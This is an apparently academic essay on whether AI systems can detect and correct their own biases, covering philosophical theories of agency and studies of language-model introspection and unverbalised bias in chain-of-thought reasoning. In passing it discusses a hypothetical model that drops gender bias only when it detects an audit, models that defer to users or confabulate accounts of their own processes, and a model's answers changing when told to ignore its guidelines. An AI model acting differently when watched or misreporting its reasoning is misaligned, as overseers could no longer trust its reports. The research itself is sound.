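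Suppose two people on the island both eat meat. One thinks it is wrong but does it anyway, while the other believes that veganism allows an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein would tell them apart by offering help. A drug that increased grit might get the first to refrain, but it would make no difference to the second, who isn't violating his own principles. The same test should work for Mr. T, the evaluator who considers gender relevant to mathematical ability. If extra time, reminders and greater self-control all left his marks for women unchanged, it would be sensible to conclude that he has no commitment to ignoring gender, rather than that he has one and keeps failing to meet it.

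Systems C and D from the hiring example make a convenient trial, because the target is known. The goal is a score free of gender bias, and the constraint is the effect of gender on the uncorrected score. The engineers can turn this effect up to 10 points, as before, or remove it. Suppose that D gives 64 in every case:

| Effect of gender | Uncorrected score | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
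| None | 64 | 58 | 64 |
| 6 points | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 points | 74 | 68 | 64 |

When there is no bias to correct, System C still subtracts 6 and penalises the candidate without reason, much as the attentive Ohio State students penalised the speaker they liked. Unlike System C, System D can adapt in either direction, at least over this range, and Fleig-Goldstein would presumably credit it with a bounded commitment to gender-neutral scoring.

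But D might still be a hidden filter that deletes gender from the file. In that case the engineers did not make its task harder, and by Fleig-Goldstein's rule the trial was no more informative than a change of paper. They would need an obstacle that makes filtering harder, such as leaving in gendered wording like that in Keita's résumés. If D's score then rose to 67, they would have found one of its limits, but if D found another way back to 64, it would have changed its strategy.

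### Current AI under the test

Fleig-Goldstein sets aside how language models are trained and considers what a finished model does when its prompt changes. He counts a prompt as an intervention on the system itself because it changes the model's *context window*, the text the model is working from.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) would answer 6 when asked for 3 + 3, but it might apologise and agree if the user insisted on 7. GPT-4 (2023) kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein sees this as a shift from deferring to the user towards putting truth first, and so as evidence of a "genuine, if bounded" commitment to rational norms. Training by reward may have produced this commitment, but he doesn't think that rules it out. He also credits weak commitments to some dogs, which learn to resist considerable temptation through rewards and punishments.

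Holding firm matters for bias too, because a system that monitors its own judgements should be able to reject false accusations as well as accept true ones. But the arithmetic example is weak evidence of such monitoring. GPT-4 gave the same answer before and after the user's objection, so the only sign that it had to compensate for anything is that a different model changed its answer. GPT-4 may simply have had a stronger tendency to write 6 after 3 + 3.

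Fleig-Goldstein points out that many image generators, given the prompt "a room with no elephant", produced a room with an elephant. When the user pointed out the mistake, they often responded with an apology and another elephant. He notes that newer models do better on such requests but make analogous mistakes. He counts it against a system when correction makes no difference, however often the user repeats it. He doesn't count the first mistake, because committed people make mistakes too. System A has the same problem, because it acknowledges a correction fluently but doesn't change its result.

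Fleig-Goldstein also thinks that AI systems have limits so unlike ours that we don't yet know how to judge them. Language models can lose track of information in the middle of a long text, and an image classifier can mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after a change to the pixels that no person could see. With people, we have a rough sense of what excuses a failure. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who keeps driving drunk should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that the main consideration is whether the agent could reasonably improve. By that standard, a hiring model that stops favouring one gender after a single correction does much better than one that needs the same correction on every file.

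### Problems with the test

Frankfurt and Korsgaard were interested in agents who hold themselves to their own standards, but in Fleig-Goldstein's test the tester supplies the goal, to avoid guessing at a system's hidden aims. He holds that if a system shows the capacity towards a goal, it has a commitment to that goal, whoever chose it. He accepts the odd consequence that someone who recycles only to fool people into trusting him has a real commitment to recycling, which serves a larger commitment to deceiving them.

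The larger commitment may matter more to an employer. A model that sets gender aside only when it detects an audit would look fully committed until someone tested it without being detected. Fleig-Goldstein replies that we face the same problem with people. That is true, although people have had fewer chances to practise on the tests used to assess them.

The best strategy is also hard to identify. Fleig-Goldstein says that an observed meta-reflective capacity *entails* a bounded commitment, so no later evidence could overturn that commitment. But to observe the capacity, we must already have judged that the system did as well as anything with its limits could. Nobody can list all the strategies open to a system with GPT-4's limits, let alone rank them. The hiring example avoids this difficulty only because the blinded baseline supplies the right answer.

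Fleig-Goldstein also defines constraints loosely. When a system fails to switch strategies, he attributes the failure to a further constraint and treats the system as still doing its best within it. To keep this explanation from being empty, he requires the tester to find the material facts behind an error, not merely to note that the system tends to make it. Yet he also lets the tester identify a constraint entirely by the conditions under which performance drops. For GPT-3, he describes the underlying constraint only as "some fact about GPT-3" that makes it defer to users, without identifying that fact.

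A simpler test would drop the demand for the best strategy and check only whether performance holds up when conditions change. Engineers already test for this and call it robustness. Fleig-Goldstein objects that robustness treats all changes alike, while his test picks out those that make the goal harder to reach. Staying vegan after a move from Portland to Berlin proves little if both cities are full of vegan restaurants. This distinction seems right and may be the most useful part of his proposal, even for someone who doubts the rest.

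However, a narrow program can pass. A few lines of code could run the hiring model on each file twice, with and without the candidate's gender, and subtract the difference from the first score. This program would handle any change in the size of the bias. It even monitors its own scores in a limited sense, but few people would say it cares about fairness.

Fleig-Goldstein is "happy to bite the bullet" on cases like this. If a smart toaster kept toasting when unplugged, fetched bread when it had none and ordered more when the bread box was empty, he would say it was committed to toasting. He is even willing to say something similar about a stream that flows around an obstacle. He says that these commitments are weak and concern trivial goals, and that responsibility requires strong commitments to norms that matter.

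That answers the charge of inconsistency. But Frankfurt and Korsgaard thought self-evaluation distinguished people from other creatures. If it comes in degrees, and even streams have a little of it, then correcting one bias in one task is very little evidence of the agency that people have. Most of the evidence would have to come from the range of obstacles a system overcomes and the range of norms it upholds.

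The test may also leave out part of Bilgrami's view that a committed agent accepts criticism as well as changing course. Fleig-Goldstein raises this objection himself, noting that language models sometimes respond to a complaint about a serious error with "That's an excellent observation". He replies that telling an error from an ordinary turn in the conversation requires meta-reflection, but he concedes that more meta-reflection may not be enough to solve the problem.

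### Reflective self-consciousness

Most research on consciousness in AI asks whether a system has experiences. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Rousse (2026) argues that researchers should also study *reflective self-consciousness*, the capacity to make up and change one's own mind about what to think and do, because moral agency and mutual accountability depend on it. In humans this capacity rests on experience, but Rousse takes seriously the speculation that a machine might have it without experiencing anything. Researchers who looked only for experience would miss such a machine, which we could hold to account for its actions even though nobody could wrong it.

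Rousse gives the example of someone who discovers an implicit bias only by observing her own behaviour, and who rejects the belief it reveals. She knows about the bias in much the way she might know about a colleague's. Rousse argues that reflective self-consciousness takes more than information about oneself, however good. A system with a perfect readout of its own states might still be what Rousse calls an "expert witness" to its mind, unable to change it.

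Rousse proposes four requirements for an artificial system. It should track its claims as lasting commitments, detect conflicts between them and new evidence, have its own motive to get things right, and revise a claim because something has shown it to be wrong. Rousse thinks that current language models clearly fall short. On this view, a model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" has adapted its output to the conversation rather than withdrawn a claim it stood behind. In support, Rousse observes that models often give way to a user even when their first answer was correct, whereas a system with real commitments would sometimes resist. How often models give way is an empirical question, and the answer varies between models. GPT-4's refusal to accept that 3 + 3 is 7 is a small example of the resistance Rousse describes.

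Rousse and Fleig-Goldstein disagree more sharply about whether commitments must last. Fleig-Goldstein allows that a model can have commitments within a single conversation. Rousse objects that in standard deployments a correction leaves no trace once the conversation ends. A hiring model might accept in the morning that it has been favouring women, lower a candidate's score to 64, and then give the same candidate 70 in a new conversation that afternoon. An employer would have good reason to find that unacceptable, but it doesn't clearly follow that the morning's correction involved no agency. A person with severe amnesia may forget by the afternoon that she caught herself being unfair, but we would not usually conclude that she never caught herself.

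## The view that agency does not depend on self-correction

Frankfurt and Korsgaard start from adult human beings, who can examine their own minds. Other philosophers start from machines or from creatures that cannot do this, and they deny that an agent must be able to correct itself. The examples of animals and infants support their view. Thermostats suggest a different claim, that a thing can correct itself without being much of an agent. The two claims need separate arguments because different examples support them.

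### Animals and infants

A toddler who drags a chair over to reach a biscuit is pursuing a goal. She has beliefs about the chair and the biscuit, but she may have none about her own beliefs. Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, notes that children acquire concepts of physical objects early and concepts of mental states much later, so for a time they cannot ask whether they should have the beliefs and desires they have. He thinks other animals can never ask this, though some experiments suggest that a few species monitor how certain they are.

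Philosophers used to be more reluctant to call such creatures agents. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong describes the once prevailing argument that action requires reason and reason requires language. Wong considers it chauvinistic to make healthy adult humans the standard for all agency, and points to Tyler Burge's account of *primitive agency*, which includes even some single-celled organisms. For Burge, an organism acts when the whole organism, not just one part, produces coordinated behaviour.

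These examples are weak objections to Frankfurt and Korsgaard, who already allow that animals act without reflecting. They are stronger objections to Bilgrami, who treats beliefs and desires as commitments and so seems to imply that the toddler has neither in the sense that matters for agency.

### Agency along several dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that agents differ in too many ways for a single scale, and rates them on five dimensions:

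| Dimension | Modest form | Demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeps seeking certain states despite disturbances | Chooses actions by working out the value of their outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without a prompt | Relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Affects a real or virtual environment under human supervision | Changes the physical world without human help |
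| Planning | Has learned to value some things as steps towards others | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs | Reflects on its reasons, and endorses or rejects them |

A system needs only the modest form of goal-directedness to be an agent. Dung's test is whether attributing goals to the system helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria pass because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, while a pocket calculator fails because it has no state that it keeps seeking.

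Self-correction is among the more demanding forms of intentionality. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to revise or endorse one's reasons are together sufficient for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Having beliefs already involves a kind of correction, since it requires adjusting them to new evidence. For example, a dog that finds its bowl empty stops expecting food there. It can update this belief without monitoring itself.

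The other dimensions all require some goal-directedness but are otherwise independent of one another. A system could be good at reviewing its reasons yet act only when prompted and affect the world only through the person who reads its answer. Dung describes plain language models as lacking autonomy and efficacy in this way, although models that now operate software by themselves would score higher. So if a hiring model starts correcting its gender bias, this may be evidence about its intentionality but not about how far ahead it can plan.

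*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), also treats agency as a profile. The profile's seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to anchor on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the floor for dust.

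Self-monitoring is on this basic list because a system that carries out a plan must track its progress. Self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms are among the later additions that make agency more sophisticated. The vacuum cleaner can detect that it has missed a corner without examining itself for bias.

### Agency as the best explanation

Another approach is to ask what best explains a system's behaviour. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will:

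- *Intentional agency*: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes controls her arm if she would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances.

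List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. When we explain why someone voted for one party, we assume that she could have voted for another. We make a similar assumption when we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. The car's circuits may allow only one next step, but List argues that several actions can be possible at the level of its beliefs and goals, because a description at that level leaves out most of the detail about its circuits. None of his conditions requires the car to assess its own beliefs or goals.

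List excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them equally well, and perhaps more simply, without mentioning choice. Dung, however, counts a chess engine as minimally goal-directed, since it can help to think of the engine as trying to capture the opponent's queen. Both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well enough. They seem to differ over how much an explanation in terms of goals must add.

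One difficulty is that the best available explanation of a system's behaviour depends partly on how much people know about it. Engineers who do not understand how a hiring model works might explain its scores by its beliefs about candidates. If they later found a simple mechanism, the case for calling the model an agent would weaken, even though the model had not changed. List can reply that a good explanation in terms of choice is only evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

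That reply leaves room for other evidence, which Wong argues we need. People readily see agency even in geometric shapes moving on a screen. Wong thinks we would stop attributing agency to a system, however well it behaved, if we discovered that nothing inside it could plausibly support agency. Many people would do so for Ned Block's conversation machine once they learned that it only looked up stored replies.

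### Devices that correct errors

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm, but it does not correct its own errors. If its sensor reads two degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20°C will keep the room at 18°C indefinitely.

Other devices do correct themselves in a limited sense. A digital kitchen scale removes a systematic error from its readings by resetting to zero when someone switches it on. Error-correcting codes repair data that a noisy connection has damaged. In the simplest version, the sender repeats each digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, so a 1 that arrives as 101 still counts as a 1. This works better for random errors than for systematic ones, because a fault that flipped the same two copies every time would always make the majority wrong.

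A fairness algorithm can come much closer to System D, the hiring system that still gave 64 after its gender bias grew from 6 points to 10. Each month, the algorithm could compare a hiring system's scores for men and women with similar qualifications and subtract the average gap from the favoured gender's scores. Once it had measured the new gap, it would also give 64. But it would make mistakes if the bias varied between candidates. If the average gap were 6 points but gender added only 2 to a candidate's score, the algorithm would turn 66 into 60, while a system that returned to its blinded baseline would give 64. A program that scored every file with and without gender would avoid this mistake.

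The scores alone don't distinguish System D from a simple device, but its behaviour in other situations might. If the hiring system also favoured graduates of one university, the fairness program would not correct that bias, whereas a manager who cared about fairness could recognise it as the same kind of problem. The program would also keep subtracting points if the employer were casting a female role in a film. A person would see that gender might be relevant there and ask whether the rule still applied. This is roughly what McGeer and Pettit mean by representing a constraint *as* a constraint.

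It is unclear from the description whether System D could do either of these things. If it couldn't, there would be little reason to call it more reflective than the kitchen scale. It matters less that engineers supplied its standard of fairness, because people also get many of their standards from parents, teachers and the law.

### Kornblith's criticism of reflection

Even if some agents cannot reflect and some devices only seem to, reflection could still be what gives people control over their own minds. Kornblith argued against this idea in his book *On Reflection* (2012), and his later essay repeats the main arguments.

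Laurence BonJour holds that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that a belief held without such reflection is unjustified. Suppose a manager believes that a candidate deserves a score of 70. She reviews her reasons and concludes that they are good. But this conclusion is also a belief, and she has not reflected on it, so by BonJour's rule it is unjustified and cannot support her belief about the candidate. If she reflects on the conclusion, she forms another belief with the same problem. She has to stop somewhere, so nobody can satisfy the rule.

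Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that Frankfurt's view faces a similar regress. If an unexamined desire for cake is just a force acting on someone, her unexamined desire to be moved by it seems to be another such force.

The regress defeats a requirement to reflect on *every* judgement, but an agent could still be required to be *able* to reflect on any particular judgement. This requirement is closer to what Korsgaard claims about human minds and to what a sensible test would measure. The manager can question her score today, and question that reassessment tomorrow if someone gives her a reason, without completing an endless series.

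Kornblith's argument about reliability is harder to avoid. People can hold only a little evidence in mind at once, and evidence for what they already believe comes to mind more easily than evidence against it. So a manager who reviews her reasons for giving 70 will probably find that they support 70. Kornblith concludes that reflection tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate.

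Kornblith also cites experiments on *choice blindness*. Experimenters ask people to choose between, say, two jams, and later ask why they chose the one they had rejected. Most people don't notice the switch, and they justify the choice as fluently as people explaining a choice they really made. He infers that we reconstruct our reasons by assuming that we were rational. The reconstruction is often right, but it is most misleading when the original decision was irrational, which is when we most need correcting.

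If so, an examiner should check whether the score moved towards the blinded baseline, and give no credit for the review itself, however thorough it sounds.

Kornblith accepts that reflection sometimes helps, and says that experiments are needed to find out when. Ambardekar objects in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* that Kornblith criticises reflection in general but considers only people reflecting alone, not social reflection. A colleague who challenges the manager's score may raise evidence that the manager would not have thought of. This is a good reason not to dismiss reflection, although the correction is then partly the colleague's achievement.

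By 2019 Kornblith had gone further, arguing that human thought is nothing like the inner argument we seem to conduct when we deliberate. On certain simplifying assumptions, checking a few hundred sentences for consistency would take until the heat death of the universe. He concludes that we cannot form beliefs by reasoning logically over everything in memory, and he regards association in a neural network as one possible alternative. His claim about human thought seems too strong, since a mind could reason from a few premises at a time and tolerate inconsistencies elsewhere. But if he is right, the absence of step-by-step argument inside a neural network would not distinguish it from a human mind.

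### Agency and answerability

A natural compromise is to treat self-correction as a mark of the grade of agency that makes someone answerable. Holding someone answerable means expecting her to give reasons for what she did and to change course if those reasons are bad. We may expect this of a manager who draws up a shortlist, but not of a dog that steals food. List similarly holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because responsibility also requires moral thought, which animals arguably lack.

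This compromise removes most of the dispute about animals and infants, though Bilgrami would still object. It does less to answer Kornblith, who agrees that adults are more complicated than dogs but denies that reflection makes them fundamentally different. He argues that if being pushed around by desires threatens freedom, adding more complicated desires does not remove the threat. The compromise also leaves open which machines, if any, have reached the higher grade.

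Accountability may not require self-correction either. Chai and Railton point out that the law can fine companies or break them up without assuming that a company has a unified mind or moral emotions. They think it is enough that companies pursue goals, can follow or violate norms, and respond to incentives, and they suggest that AI agents could be accountable in much the same sense. However, penalising a company is different from asking it for reasons. A company fined for discrimination can also investigate its hiring, find out what went wrong and change its procedures. If it could only pay the fine, a regulator could still use fines to influence its behaviour, but there would be little point in asking it to explain itself.

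## Whether a language model's talk about its bias can be more than text

Asking a hiring system to explain a score is useful only if the explanation depends on how the system reached the score. Suppose it gives a candidate 70 and then writes, "I may have rated her too highly because she is a woman." A sceptic thinks a language model would write such sentences whether or not gender had affected the score. On the functional view, what matters about a state is what it does rather than what it is made of, so the sentence is a real self-report if the bias caused it.

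### The argument from imitation

A model's admission of bias, like System A's assurance, may be just a kind of sentence that training has made common. The training text is full of such admissions, and the people who rank a model's replies may well prefer a self-critical tone. An admission is evidence of bias in the score only if the model is more likely to write it when the bias is there, and training could make it equally likely either way.

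In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used small models with published training text to find where a similar habit of speech comes from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in the sample conversations used to train one model, OLMo 2, as an assistant. Four trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the model's use of such disclaimers, but 0.65 billion tokens of sample conversations made them routine. Šekrst had expected the model to pick them up from the web.

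The finished assistant's account of itself also depended heavily on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Asked for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day, with river walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25 responses.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Šekrst counted statements about being an AI, not admissions of bias. Admissions of bias probably have a more mixed origin, since ordinary writing often contains them. But the way assistants are trained raises the same worry about both kinds of statement, because the people who rank a model's replies see only the text and usually cannot tell when a statement about its inner workings is false.

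Bias is a partial exception, because developers can measure it. They could remove gender from the file, check whether the score changed, and reward the model for admitting bias only when it had. A model trained this way might still infer its bias from clues available to an outsider, but it would be more likely to admit bias when gender had affected the score than when it hadn't.

### When a self-report counts as real

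Šekrst holds that a report is testimony about a state only if the state helped to produce it. A recording of someone saying "It is raining" is not evidence of today's weather, even if it happens to be raining. The functional view accepts much the same standard, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether language models can give a real self-report.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the report to that state or mechanism, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and it applies regardless of what the system is made of or where it learned its words.

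They illustrate it with two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, they asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process behind it. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. Other parts of the description were a little more accurate. For instance, the rhymes in the opening lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was mimicking how human writers talk, because that explains the description far better than any link to what happened inside the model.

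The other example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If one token is 9 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5. Whoever runs the model chooses the setting, and the model cannot read it. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it did not have one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat.

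Comșa and Shanahan then asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from the result. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that it was high. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They use the example to illustrate their definition. They did not measure how often the model was right, but they say it was sometimes wrong.

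A hiring model could report a bias in the same way. It could score a file with and without the candidate's gender, get 70 and 64, and write that gender had added 6 points. The bias would have caused the gap between the scores, which in turn would have caused the report. If the model then chose 64 as its final score because of that gap, that would be self-correction on the functional view. System A's assurance that it had guarded against gender bias looks more like the account of the elephant poem.

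Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may be able to introspect, and may even be better at it than people.

### Learned words and real causes

An obvious reply to the imitation argument is that where a model learned its words doesn't determine why it uses them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a rival explanation can explain away a mental state only if it is incompatible with the mental explanation and better than it. They think "it only predicts the next token" often fails both conditions. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, so a system could learn arithmetic by learning to predict text. The phrase also fits any output, so it doesn't help us predict what a model will write.

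Training explains why a model has the words to admit bias, but not why it would use them about one candidate and not another. If a model admitted bias only for the files in which gender had affected its score, imitation would be only part of the explanation at most. Šekrst accepts the general point that a complete account of where a sentence's form came from leaves open whether an inner state also contributed, but she thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who cites the sentence as evidence of such a state.

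Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the imitation argument is stronger against reports of conscious experience, because training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains those reports completely. Reports of bias are an easier case for the functional view, since a bias is an effect on a score and even a sceptic can agree that a language model has biases.

People also learn from others how to describe themselves, and they confabulate, as the shoppers with the stockings did. If learned words and frequent mistakes ruled out real self-reports, people couldn't give them either. Šekrst replies that we have independent evidence that people's reports depend on inner states. For example, reports of a sensation change with the strength of the stimulus, and researchers can measure how well people judge their own accuracy. In blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, people respond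 to objects that they say they cannot see, which shows that a report can fail to match the underlying process.

This is a good answer for sensations but a weaker one for biases. The shoppers had no special insight into what had swayed them, and Šekrst herself treats reports like theirs as discredited. The sceptic can still say that people monitor themselves in other ways, such as by noticing how sure they are, so it is more plausible that some of their reports of bias come from monitoring. But it would be unfair to reject a model's reports because it lacks a kind of insight that people mostly lack too.

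### Whether there is anyone to introspect

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that even if a model's reports did depend on its internal states, this would not be introspection, because the model has no lasting subject to do it. A fictional character's diary may be full of self-examination without the character examining anything. The diary at least has an author, whereas Zakharova argues that a chatbot has behind it only a series of separate computations, perhaps in different data centres, linked by a transcript that the system rereads at each turn. She draws here on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, and on Derek Parfit's view that a person persists through memories, beliefs and intentions connected by the right kind of cause. In her view, rereading a transcript is not that kind of connection.

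Zakharova anticipates the reply that a subject might exist for only a moment and still introspect. Comșa and Shanahan partly avoid the problem by asking for the sentence and the estimate in a single response. Correcting a score also takes only one response, so it doesn't obviously need a subject that lasts longer.

Zakharova's next objection is that models rely on the wrong kind of information. Following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, she says that I may be wrong about whether I am hungry, but when I introspect I cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Gemini could be wrong about whose temperature it was judging, because it relied on a sentence that anybody could read and could have judged another system's sentence the same way. A person might likewise reread her own muddled paragraph about elephants and infer that whoever wrote it was anxious. *Privileged Self-Access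 Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) supports this objection, since the models it tested were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures. Asking them for factual or crazy text also swayed their answers.

This is a strong reason not to call the temperature example introspection. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection in a deliberately broad way, but even they exclude a scientist who learns about her mind by applying a theory to her behaviour. But noticing a bias doesn't require introspection. A manager may go through last year's shortlists and discover that she favoured graduates of her own university. Any colleague could have found the same pattern, and she could have mistaken a colleague's shortlists for her own. She has still noticed her bias and can correct it. Self-correction therefore remains possible, even though an accurate report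 is not enough to establish privileged access.

Zakharova argues that a purely functional notion of introspection includes far too much. The immune system monitors and regulates the body without introspecting. A smart heating system doesn't introspect either, though it compares the temperatures of several rooms, adjusts them and sends updates to its owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova replies that if its readings happened to match someone's mental states closely, the functional notion would count that person as introspecting when they checked the display.

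People who hold the functional view therefore have reason to be cautious about treating self-monitoring as evidence of agency. Even the short program that scores every file twice could genuinely report a 6-point bias without being much of an agent.

### Arguments from how the models are built

Other sceptics think that the design of language models settles the matter before anyone tests them. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms, and so cannot be agents. The argument has four main premises:

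1. An agent must treat some boundaries as absolute, rather than as costs to weigh against benefits.
2. It must have an alarm that halts its processing when it is about to cross such a boundary, and this alarm cannot itself depend on reasoning.
3. In a language model trained on human feedback, maximising a single number, the reward, determines everything the model does.
4. A system that only maximises a single number can have neither absolute boundaries nor such an alarm.

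For instance, if a model assigns 100 points to accuracy, it will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma contrasts an autopilot, which keeps calculating when its instruments contradict each other, with a human pilot, who stops because it would be wrong to continue. She argues that training a model to refuse certain requests or training it on written principles doesn't help, because either one only adds another weight to the sum. Even a model that represents a norm internally, she says, has no mechanism that could enforce it.

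The weakest premise is that maximising reward determines everything a model does. Training uses a reward to adjust the network's weights, but the finished model doesn't normally calculate a reward when it answers. It runs whatever procedure training has left in place, and that procedure need not weigh one value against another. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet people don't make every decision by estimating how many descendants they will have. Similarly, training that heavily penalised any effect of gender might produce a network that ignored gender altogether, whatever other values were at stake. Finding out whether training has produced such a network requires examining the network, because knowing that it was optimised isn't enough.

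The requirement that the alarm work without reasoning is also doubtful, at least for bias. Sarma argues that a monitor that reasons would need another monitor to check it, and so on, a regress much like the one Kornblith finds in BonJour's rule. But the manager who finds a pattern in her shortlists notices her bias by reasoning, without completing an endless series of checks.

Sarma also treats people and models differently when they fail. She concludes that a model that gives up a boundary under enough pressure never had one, but when a person does the same, she allows that agents exercise their abilities to varying degrees, depending on expertise, context and mental load. She accepts that no outside observation can show conclusively that the alarm exists, even in people, so a model that never crossed the boundary wouldn't prove her wrong. Her argument still gives a reason to test models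 under pressure, for example by having a user insist on the biased score.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a narrower conclusion, that language models cannot be morally responsible. He argues that only an agent that can make commitments can be responsible. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must have meaning for it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. He considers language models to be like the thermometer. They compute probabilities and pick tokens partly at random, and in his view randomness doesn't make an output the model's own choice.

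Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but that doesn't show that a system which uses randomness never chooses. His weakest premise is that models lack meaningful thoughts and actions of their own. He supports it mainly by describing how they generate text, but that description would fit a model whether or not it checked its score against a standard. He says that training doesn't use sampling, which is true of ordinary pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, in which developers score answers that the model has sampled. He also replies to functionalists that matching inputs and outputs is not enough for meaning. Most functionalists would agree, because their theory is about the causes and effects of a system's internal states.

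Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, object that a language model doesn't produce or sustain itself through its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Their premises come from theories that model agency on living things, so someone who doesn't accept those theories has little reason to accept the conclusion. Even on their view, a model could detect and remove a bias, though the norms it applied would come from elsewhere.

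### What each side predicts

Experiments cannot settle all of these disagreements. If a model reported every one of its biases correctly, Zakharova could still deny that there was a subject, and Keshet could still deny that the reports meant anything to the model. The imitation argument is easier to test, because it implies that a model's words don't depend on its actual bias:

| Change | If admissions are imitation | If the bias causes them |
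|---|---|---|
| Engineers remove the bias but keep the same file and question | The model admits bias as often as before | It admits bias less often |
| A user wrongly accuses the model of bias | It tends to agree | It tends to disagree |
| Engineers add a bias that nobody would expect | It names a familiar one, such as gender | It names the new one |

An imitator should also know no more about itself than about similar systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. By contrast, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model trained to make certain decisions could come to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so. In the models that did so, the internal processes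 behind the decisions and the descriptions were also more alike. The functional view doesn't imply that every model can do this, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ability that exists but usually fails.

The two sides also expect different corrections. A model that has only learned what a correction looks like should change its score by an amount that seems reasonable, but a correction caused by monitoring should vary with the size of the bias, as System D's did.

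## Whether models' stated reasons mention what biased them

If a model notices that gender has raised a candidate's score, its chain of thought is the most likely place for this to appear, because the model writes it before giving the score. Researchers can look there without asking leading questions. They change one detail of the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the detail.

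### Searching for unmentioned biases

Most such studies start from a bias that the researchers already suspect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated pipeline that finds its own suspects. They ran it on seven language models and three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan, or admit a student to university. The pipeline works in five steps:

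1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and lists features that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion. It never sees what the tested model decided.
2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it. Another language model throws out any feature whose two versions differ in other ways as well. This step eliminated 42% of the candidates.
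3. The tested model reasons about each version and makes a decision.
4. The pipeline counts the decisions that flip between the two versions, and tests whether significantly more of them flip in one direction than in the other.
5. A language model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. The pipeline drops the feature if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.

Arcuschin and colleagues call whatever survives an *unverbalised bias*.

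A single flip proves little, since chance or a trivial rewording can change a close decision. But if a feature had no effect, about as many decisions would flip one way as the other. The pipeline uses McNemar's test to measure how unlikely the observed imbalance would be in that case. It also divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features it tests, because testing many features that have no effect would otherwise produce a few lopsided results by chance.

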